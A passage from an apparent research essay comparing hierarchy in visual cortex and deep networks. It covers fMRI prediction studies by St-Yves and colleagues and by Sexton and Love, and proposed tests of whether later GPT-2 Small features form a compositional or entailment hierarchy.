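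| Entailment index | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Only integration appears in all three. The multi-branch network predicts V4 mostly from its lower layers, so it has no compositional hierarchy, and its entailment index is low. Applying the entailment test to the brain activity itself gave an index of 0.0, but noise makes this result hard to interpret.

#### What the result means for the brain

The experiment shows that predicting fMRI activity in V1 to V4 as accurately as current networks do doesn't require a compositional or entailment hierarchy, though the brain may still have one. The multi-branch network is clearly wrong as a wiring diagram of the brain, because removing its V1 branch would not affect V4, whereas inactivating V1 in real brains greatly reduces activity in V2, V3 and V4.

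Both networks also started with the first two layers of AlexNet, which stayed fixed during the main training. The four branches shared these layers, so the result concerns only the steps after them. The networks explained between 37% and 78% of the variance that any model could explain, so a hierarchy might still matter for the rest. fMRI also combines the first response to a picture with later feedback. St-Yves and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with faster recordings, since hierarchy might be necessary for predicting the earliest activity. They did not test LOC, where Güçlü and van Gerven found the largest increase in best layer.

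The result offers a simpler explanation for the gradient. V4 has larger receptive fields, so a single stack of convolutional layers tends to represent it in deeper layers, which also involve more nonlinear steps. The compositional hierarchy could then be a by-product of receptive field size, which also confounds comparisons between single neurons.

### Feeding brain activity into a network

A layer can predict a brain area's activity well without doing the same job as that area. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, proposed a stricter test. They fitted a linear translation from an area's activity to the activity of one layer in VGG-16, an image classifier. For new pictures, they replaced the layer's activity with the translated brain activity, ran the remaining layers, and checked whether the network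 recognised the object. If V1 does the job of an early layer, its translated activity should give better recognition at that layer than at any other.

In two fMRI datasets, every brain area, even V1, worked best when connected to a late layer of the network. The same was true of V4 and IT in macaque recordings, where the researchers compared the network's answers when connected to these areas with its answers to the actual pictures.

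One objection is that early layers need more detail than a brain scan provides. Sexton and Love reply that poor data cannot establish a correspondence with an early layer. In one control, they replaced the brain activity with the pictures, reduced to 1,200 numbers each. The earliest layers worked best, so the method is not biased towards late layers. In a second control, they added random noise to a layer, and later layers reduced the noise's effect. However, neither control fully reproduces a voxel, which averages over many neurons and may lose the fine detail that early layers represent.

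Sexton and Love's explanation is that later areas send information about the object back to earlier ones. The macaque recordings were fast enough to test this, so they checked whether past activity in V4 or IT helped to predict later activity in the other. For the overall firing rate, V4 first predicted IT. For the information that helped the network to recognise the object, IT first predicted V4, and later each predicted the other. *High-level visual prediction errors in early visual cortex* also links early visual cortex to high-level information, specifically how an unexpected picture differs from the expected one. It measures high-level difference using layer 8 of AlexNet, with an untrained copy as a control.

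Both patterns can hold at once. Most of the activity in V1 may reflect simple features, which an early layer predicts best, while a small part carries information about the object that only a late layer can predict. The complexity we attribute to V1 then depends on which part we measure. The same problem arises with a transformer's late layers, which still hold simpler features from early ones.

### Which kind of hierarchy longer descriptions would indicate

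The component count was not designed to detect any of the three kinds of hierarchy. Whether a longer description is evidence for one of them depends on why it is longer.

| What makes late descriptions longer | Kind of hierarchy it could indicate |
|---|---|
| more alternatives in a list | none |
| conditions on more tokens, or on tokens further apart | integration |
| conditions that have to be checked one after another | compositional |
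| parts that match features from earlier layers | entailment |

Integration is the easiest to connect with the rise that Boggust and colleagues measured, because part of that rise came from sequences, which depend on more than one position in the text. But combining positions doesn't require more steps. If the embeddings already mark locations and dates, a single layer of attention could collect all three parts of a sequence such as "born", a location and a date.

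To test for a compositional hierarchy, we would have to count the steps needed to compute each feature. Grammatical depth is closer to this than component count, but it also depends on the vocabulary, and a network may compute a feature in fewer steps than its description suggests. The multi-branch design could test this more directly. For a sample of features from each layer of GPT-2 Small, we could train separate small transformers of the same width, with one, two or three layers, to predict from the text where each feature fires. We would then record the fewest layers that reach a set accuracy. If late features need more layers than early ones, they form a compositional hierarchy. If they don't, but their descriptions are longer, the extra length comes from something else.

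Entailment is harder to test in a transformer than in an image network. The test that St-Yves and colleagues used would probably give a high index even if no late feature depended on the early ones, because the residual stream carries early features forward regardless. We would have to remove an early feature and see whether later features change. For example, if the feature for a politician's surname is built from an earlier feature for political titles, it should stop firing when we remove the title feature.
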